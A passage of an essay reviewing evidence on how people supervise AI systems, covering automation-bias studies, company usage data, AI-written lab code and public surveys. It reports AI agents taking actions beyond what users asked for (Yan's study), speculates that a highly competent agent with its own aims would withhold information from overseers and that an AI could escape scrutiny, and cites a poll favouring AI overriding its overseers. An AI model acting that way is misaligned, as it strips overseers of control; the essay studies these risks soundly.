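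A later experiment with radiologists came closer to testing the effect of a good track record. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those suggestions from the effect of trust the radiologists already had.

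### Recruiters with a better algorithm

Athey and colleagues' model predicted that a person's effort would fall as an AI became more reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so he knew how good at maths each candidate was.

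In one experiment, recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. Those with an AI were told how accurate it was and practiced with it on eight applications. Recruiters with the 85% AI then followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI, and spent less time on each application.

Dell'Acqua concluded that the better AI led to worse decisions, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only when recruiters' confidence was taken into account. Combining their decisions to interview or reject with their confidence ratings gave a ten-point scale from a very confident no to a very confident yes. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) used Dell'Acqua's results to calculate the accuracy of the decisions without the confidence ratings.

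| AI given to the recruiter | AI's own accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the better AI would have scored about 85% by always agreeing with it. They scored 74%, so they must have rejected good advice in at least one case in ten. Collins suggests that people shouldn't do simple prediction tasks like this at all. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

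Dell'Acqua expected a different result because his mathematical model assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer, so any drop in effort lowers accuracy. The recruiters without AI presumably made an effort and were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had just completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer language models have since overtaken. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

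The doctors who received error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

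The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Another study, of 223 health professionals, suggests that it can be. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below what it had been without AI advice.

In practice, an AI's advice is usually a mixture of good and bad, and the good can outweigh the bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. The model made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110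 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the sources weren't randomly assigned, so the misleading ones may have come up in harder cases. But the doctors were following the usual advice to check the sources, and doing so often led them to the wrong answer.

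Programmers also had trouble with errors that left no obvious sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete tasks with an AI coding agent, which can write and change a program by itself. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed an automatic test, and sometimes it had a defect that passed the tests. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Defects that pass the tests go against Bainbridge's 1983 advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

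The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

### Giving up on a machine too soon

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could base a forecast on a statistical model or on human judgement. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of many who had seen it do better than a person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It would tend to slow the hospital's handover of decisions, because each visible mistake would make people less willing to continue.

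Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people's trust in current chatbots depends on whether they learn about the chatbots' mistakes. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model, and could then change their answers. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

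When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answer, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People relied heavily on the models from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence of mistakes. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI system may be able to escape scrutiny without a long record in settings where mistakes come to light late or not at all, as when the hospital's frail patients became ill again and went to a different hospital.

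Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, some doctors have made results worse by using their own judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The doctors with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which they report its accuracy. After seeing its answers, the doctors were right somewhat less often than that across the whole study.

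Cardiologists did much better with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which they judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning things it had made up. In one response, AMIE said a heart scan showed an abnormality that the scan report didn't mention. The cardiologists usually caught the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used AMIE.

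The two results probably differ largely because a cardiologist can check a sentence against a scan report, while nobody can judge a stranger's mathematical ability from a CV. A hospital could find out whether its nurses' overrides are worthwhile by looking at what happened after each one. If patients would have done better under the system's plan, the nurses should override it less often, or only when they have information that it lacks.

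*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions also misled less experienced readers the most. The people who gain the most from advice may therefore be the worst at checking it. A hospital that replaces senior staff with juniors and a good AI system could improve its average results while losing the people who would notice a bad result.

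### Making people decide first

The best-tested way to keep people alert is to ask for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The methods reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

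Deciding before seeing the system's answer gives only partial protection. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all decided first, yet they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. And if nurses had to plan every bed before seeing the system's plan, the hospital would save no labour. They could instead do this for one allocation in twenty, which would take much less work, keep them in practice, and let the hospital regularly compare their plans with the system's.

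### Planting errors and varying reliability

Planted errors have a longer history in airport security, where software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in simulated luggage missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when one bag in a hundred did. In later work, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but they also raised more false alarms.

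Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors damage trust less if the supervisor learns immediately which ones were fake, and so doesn't blame the machine for them. They still take time, and they resemble only the failures that somebody thought of planting. The luggage experiments also involved searching pictures, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well for a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

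Planted errors would also show whether the hospital's nurses were still checking for mistakes. If they catch 60% of planted errors, then 300 reviews that found nothing count as about 180 thorough ones. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the system's failure rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%. If they catch only 30% next year, the hospital will know that its clean record has become weaker evidence.

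Varying a machine's reliability worked well in the flight simulator, but it is a poor remedy for a very good machine. Based on Parasuraman and colleagues' detection rates, a person and a machine that consistently caught 87.5% of faults would together have dealt with about 92%. With the alternating machine, they would have dealt with about 95%, even though the machine was worse on average. But a machine that catches 99% of faults would, together with an inattentive person, deal with more than 99%. Alternating it with the simulator's poor version would reduce that to about 96%, even if the person became much more alert.

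### Explanations, second reviews and rules

Explanations from the AI have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance and some in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. Reviews by a second AI don't clearly solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model helped expert programmers find more of the minor problems in code, but not more of the serious ones, and didn't save them time.

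Another idea is to let people set rules in advance, so that they don't have to judge every action when they are tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who weren't professional programmers. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

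The group that wrote rules stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for the people who judged every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why people approved more when they had written the rules themselves. But a hospital board's mandate could fail in the same way if it mostly requires the system to ask somebody.

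### How far a short experiment can go

Researchers have to use high error rates to see enough errors to study. The language model's advice was wrong in half the cases for one group of doctors in Pakistan, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted. If the advice had been wrong once in a thousand cases, the Pakistani trial, with 264 diagnoses, would most likely have included no wrong advice, and researchers would have needed about 100,000 diagnoses to see a hundred errors. The luggage experiments suggest that people would miss a larger share of such rare errors, but researchers can't measure how much larger from a trial in which half the advice was wrong.

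The stakes were low too. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, and the doctors' patients were hypothetical. A doctor who could lose a licence over a real patient might check more carefully. Small payments for accuracy don't seem to be enough, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

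These experiments are too short to measure how fast skills such as reading mammograms fade, or whether occasional practice preserves them. The participants also couldn't do most of what an institution does. A hospital can weaken its oversight by cutting a daily review that found nothing, running so full that only the system can manage it, or no longer training new staff to take over, and it can strengthen its oversight by hiring a specialist, rotating tired staff or investigating a death. A large hospital group could test some of this by keeping the daily review on randomly chosen wards for several years and then giving nurses from every ward the same set of planted errors.

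## How people supervise AI systems in use today

A trial like that would take a hospital group several years. The companies that sell AI systems already have records of millions of sessions in which people were doing real work and could lose time or money if it was wrong. The most detailed records are of programmers, who were the first to give long tasks to AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages.

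### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the fullest account of how people supervise AI systems in use, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, such as editing a file, but users can instead approve everything in advance. Either way, they can interrupt it while it works.

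Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from a user's instruction until Claude stops working.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, but have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

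That may be right, but the figures could be the same even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each action can block a bad one by refusing it, so they have little need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with automatic approval | 20% | 40% |
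| Turns interrupted, approving each action (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Turns interrupted, automatic approval (assumed) | 21% | 21% |
| Turns interrupted overall | 5% | 9% |

The move to automatic approval would then explain the whole rise. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session. To learn whether oversight improved or worsened, it would also need to know how many mistakes people missed in each kind.

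Many interruptions aren't checks. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Others had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

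The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Most people who distrusted the tool would have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from distrustful users leaving, rather than from individual users coming to trust the tool more.

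Anthropic's figures for its own staff raise the same problem as the hospital nurses. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had just stopped checking, their results should have got worse, so this suggests they had less to correct. But Claude itself read each session and judged whether the task had succeeded, so a mistake that neither the engineer nor Claude noticed would have counted as a success.

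### Less supervision on harder work

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none.

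Understandably, nobody wants to approve every step of a thousand-step task, but this means that human involvement was lowest where a mistake would probably be hardest to find later. In Claude Code, Claude partly compensated by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions are useful when an agent is unsure what the user wants. They would be much less useful against an agent with aims of its own, because Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a highly competent agent of that kind has the least reason to keep its principal informed.

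Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that people hand over work more slowly than they could. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns (one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little as many new users arrived. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released better models, so capability alone probably doesn't explain it. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The models have since improved a great deal, so these figures may understate how long people let agents run today.

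### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to itself or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

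The split between users and Claude is a little like the one between British politicians, who set the inflation target, and the Bank of England, which decides how to meet it. But the Bank has no say over its target, while Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions. Critics can also judge the Bank by the inflation figure, whereas a user who wants to check Claude's choices has to read its output, which averaged about 2,400 words per instruction. That would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and code takes longer to read than prose.

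The people who knew the most about a task delegated the most. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts also got better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts ended in success with solid evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

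This supports the idea of better-aimed oversight more strongly than the interruption rates do, because it links how people delegate to how the work turned out. But the measure of expertise is partly circular, because Claude rated users partly on whether they corrected it or it corrected them. A user could therefore look more expert because the session went well. Passing tests is also weak evidence that work is free of the silent defects that the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed.

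If expertise makes delegation work, organisations need to keep producing experts. Many of today's expert programmers learned by writing code themselves, much as the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned by running them by hand. A seven-month study can't show whether people who start out by delegating will become equally good at noticing mistakes.

### Code written at the AI companies

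AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production software as of May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. The Decoder reports in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* that Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review. That share was 25% in October 2024.

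The share of code that an AI agent writes doesn't show who is in control. An engineer can tell an agent exactly what to change and reject the result twice, and the agent will still have written all of the code. Google's safety report for one of its newest models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a more useful figure. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The report also found that AI hadn't significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of it.

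This is good evidence that the leading laboratories still supervise their agents, but weaker evidence about how well they do it, since "steer or contribute" could mean anything from a careful redesign to a one-line instruction. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need forty to review eight times as much code with the same care. Presumably, some of that review must be done by other AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues expected, or not done at all.

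The situation at Google was also changing within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later AI systems, so his remark doesn't flatly contradict the October report, in which people were still involved.

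He had also said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of its computing budget. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and that people can see their reasoning. The laboratory hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they control. Choosing experiments is closer to the hospital's bed allocation than writing code is, because it decides who gets a scarce resource. Agents could take over more and more of the decisions about what is worth trying while engineers still steered 88% of code changes, so the 88% figure would not show the shift.

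### Conversations about personal decisions

People also ask AI systems for advice that no automatic test can check. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. It looks at how often a conversation might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

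The researchers could see only the conversations, not what happened to people afterwards, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have one of these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 set aside purely technical conversations and rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions, and the researchers validated its ratings against human ones. For example, a user with common symptoms might fear a rare disease. The potential for false beliefs is "none" if Claude explains that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

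| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, though a rate of 1 in 1,300 would still mean more than a thousand conversations in a sample of this size. Severe cases were most common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, people treated Claude as an extreme kind of authority, sometimes calling it "Master" or asking its permission for everyday decisions.

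Anthropic's summary of the study stresses that Claude wasn't pushing these people. They asked what they should do, or for a message to send to a partner, and usually accepted the answer with little objection. In doing so, they handed Claude authority on a very small scale, which didn't require Claude to have any aim beyond being helpful.

Users liked these conversations at the time. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, approval fell below average, and some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving good ratings. (The researchers were comparing different conversations, and hadn't asked the same people twice.)

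A company that judged its system by these ratings would be measuring too early, because any regret comes after the rating. People who never find out that a belief is false won't regret it at all. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

The rate of moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This trend comes only from conversations that users had rated, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had changed how they used Claude or whether different people were submitting ratings. The figures for severe cases are also sensitive to small classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, those errors would account for about a quarter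 of the reported rate of 1 in 1,300. It may also have missed real cases.

### What company records leave out

Only the companies have records on this scale, and these can reveal trends and rare events that no laboratory experiment could. But the records don't show how carefully people review the AI's work, because an engineer who reads a proposed change closely and one who barely looks at it leave the same approval. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff review the code after it leaves Anthropic's service. The June study left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use and are likely to have the least supervision.

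Having Claude classify the sessions protects users' privacy, since no employee has to read them. It also means that the system judging the supervision may have the same blind spots as the system being supervised. Human raters checked some of the classifications, but in the experiments, people had much the same difficulty with plausible mistakes.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. It argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Independent experiments support part of this argument, since participants often approve things they shouldn't. But in Yan's experiment, people who judged every action stopped more unwanted ones than people who set rules in advance. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing data that critics can use against it. Outside researchers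 could learn more if companies let them plant harmless defects in the work of consenting users.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

Records of AI use also can't show what people could do without the AI. *Who's in Charge?* points out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, but satellite navigation has left most people better able to get where they want to go. For a doctor, losing a skill matters if patients will need it when the AI is absent or wrong.

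A Polish study of colonoscopy, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, offers some of the first evidence from ordinary medical practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it for some procedures and not others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

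Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they examined patients without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without it, doctors would find no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

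The design can't establish that, because other things changed at the same time. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. The centres were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Counting the procedures with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first.

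The procedures done with AI are a further reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Yet randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so much that AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients and working conditions made adenomas harder to find. In the second case, AI did not cause all of the 6-point drop.

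Three months is also a very short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. They may instead have lost a habit, such as looking into every fold of the bowel without waiting for a box to appear on the screen, which might return quickly once they knew about the problem. A better study would randomly choose which doctors got the system first, and would test all the doctors without it on the same recorded procedures, before and after the first group used it. That would separate the effect on the doctors from any change in their patients.

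### Albania's AI minister

The programmers and doctors in these studies had at least some experience of an AI system's work before they relied on it, but Albania's government announced a transfer of authority before gaining such experience. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders from the ministries, and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption. Reuters noted that the government gave no details of human oversight and didn't address the risk that someone could manipulate the system.

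Diella's track record was only in helping people find services and obtain documents on the government's website, which it had done since January 2025. Success at that is little evidence that it could tell an honest bid from a rigged one when bidders are trying to deceive it to gain millions of euros.

The case for the plan rested on distrust of officials and needed hardly any evidence about the AI. Rogoff's argument for an independent central banker has the same form, but it requires a banker whom the government can't easily influence. A government agency developed Diella with Microsoft's help, and a presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Anyone who could change its instructions could have steered contracts while the public believed that no human was involved.

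Rama dropped the promise in November 2026, when he said that decisions would stay with people. Albania therefore doesn't show what happens when an AI system awards a country's contracts, but it does show that a government may promise a system that authority before anyone has tested it at the job. The government could still test Diella fairly cheaply by having it score each tender privately while officials made the decision. Auditors could then compare its scores with the officials' decisions once the roads and schools had been built.

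## What surveys and votes show about trading checks for results

Edi Rama promised Albanians an AI minister without holding a vote on it. Polls in other countries have found large majorities for or against similar ideas, depending on the wording.

### Rule by experts

For its report *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries in 2023 about five ways of governing. One was a system in which "experts, not elected officials, make decisions" according to what they think is best for the country. In the median country, 58% called this a good way to govern. Support ranged from about four in ten in Brazil, France and Israel to about eight in ten in Hungary and India, and had risen since 2017 in most of the countries.

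People could approve of several systems at once, so support for expert rule doesn't mean that most people want to replace their parliaments. Median support was 77% for representative democracy and 70% for direct votes on laws. In a country where 58% like expert rule and 77% like rule by representatives, at least 35% must like both. Some of them may only want politicians to listen to experts more.

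Performance seems to matter. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled Covid-19 well, 59% favoured expert rule, compared with 35% of those who thought the officials had handled it badly. Output legitimacy would predict this, though people who already trusted experts probably judged them more kindly. Fewer people are impressed by credentials alone. In a December 2025 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 82% of Americans agreed that graduating from a top university doesn't make someone better qualified to govern.

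### Trusting a chatbot and giving it power

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series of international online surveys of about a thousand people per round. It found that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

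Fewer people, 37%, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. (The organisation's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for nearly the same question, perhaps by confusing it with the figure for trust.) The share rose slowly over three rounds in 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, but it was back at 36.6% in the ninth round. The models improved a lot, so if better performance steadily increased agreement, the share would probably have risen more.

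Even fewer people want AI to make the decision. In the ninth round, 3.7% said they would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. So at most about one in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better than politicians wanted it to. But only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, even though in practice people leave thousands of public decisions to officials because they have no time to make them. This suggests that respondents were describing an ideal.

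Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of participants said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. This is the best survey evidence that good results wouldn't be enough. In an earlier round, though, 28% thought an AI should go against the rules or the people in charge when it works out that this would give a better result, which comes close to endorsing unchecked authority. The ninth round's participants were mostly under 35, urban and comfortable online, so none of these figures describes the world's population.

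People are more likely to distrust AI companies than chatbots. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reported that 36.9% of respondents distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted chatbots. A company can change how its chatbot answers, so anyone who relies on the chatbot also relies on the company.

### How European answers change with the question

In 2019, an annual technology survey by IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make important decisions about running their country (Landi, 2019, *A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians*). In 2021, the university announced that over half of Europeans supported "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms".

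IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked about reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use people's data "to maximise your interests", and 51% were in favour. The question assumed the algorithm would work as promised and mentioned no risks. In the same survey, only about a third preferred an AI to a civil servant for decisions on their welfare payments or work visa, although respondents were told that AI is often more accurate than people.

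By October 2025, IE University was getting a very different result. Its *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reported that 90.3% of 3,010 people chose a human boss "who sometimes makes mistakes" over an AI boss "who is flawless". Opinion may have shifted since 2021, but the questions also differ. People talk to their boss most weeks and may never meet their member of parliament. Some respondents also may not have believed that an AI could be flawless.

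IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) has the most useful question, because it separates AI with human supervision from AI without it.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding welfare payments | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
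| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Most people accept AI for the first four tasks, but fewer than a quarter accept it for any task without supervision. The survey didn't record how much supervision respondents had in mind. The imaginary hospital could have told its patients that people supervised its system both when two nurses reviewed every bed and after the board cut the review to a monthly sample.

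An even larger majority, 86.5%, wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for these tasks. But 60.9% weren't aware that their government used AI to deliver any public services, and people can't object to reduced supervision of a system they don't know about.

### Accuracy, appeals and human decision-makers

Surveys with separate questions about accuracy and oversight can't show how people would trade one against the other. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They set each system's features at random, so they could measure how much each feature changed people's choices on its own.

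| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

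Accuracy mattered more than the right to appeal, but only because the researchers compared such different error rates. If the effect is roughly proportional, cutting the error rate by five percentage points would be worth about 7 points, less than half as much as the right to appeal. The error rates of two competing AI systems may well be that close.

Applicants also valued the right to appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Someone who wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes should value it more when mistakes are common. They apparently had another reason to value it too, such as being treated with respect, so a more accurate system wouldn't make them willing to give it up. But the study didn't test error rates below 10%, and the appeals were free and hypothetical.

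Less reassuringly, Wang and colleagues also found that applicants liked a process in which the AI screened out some applicants and a human chose among the rest (25.7 points) almost as much as one in which the AI only made suggestions (28.7 points). In the screening process, no human would see an application that the AI had rejected. People may therefore be satisfied when a human has formal authority over a decision, even if the AI has real authority over most of it.

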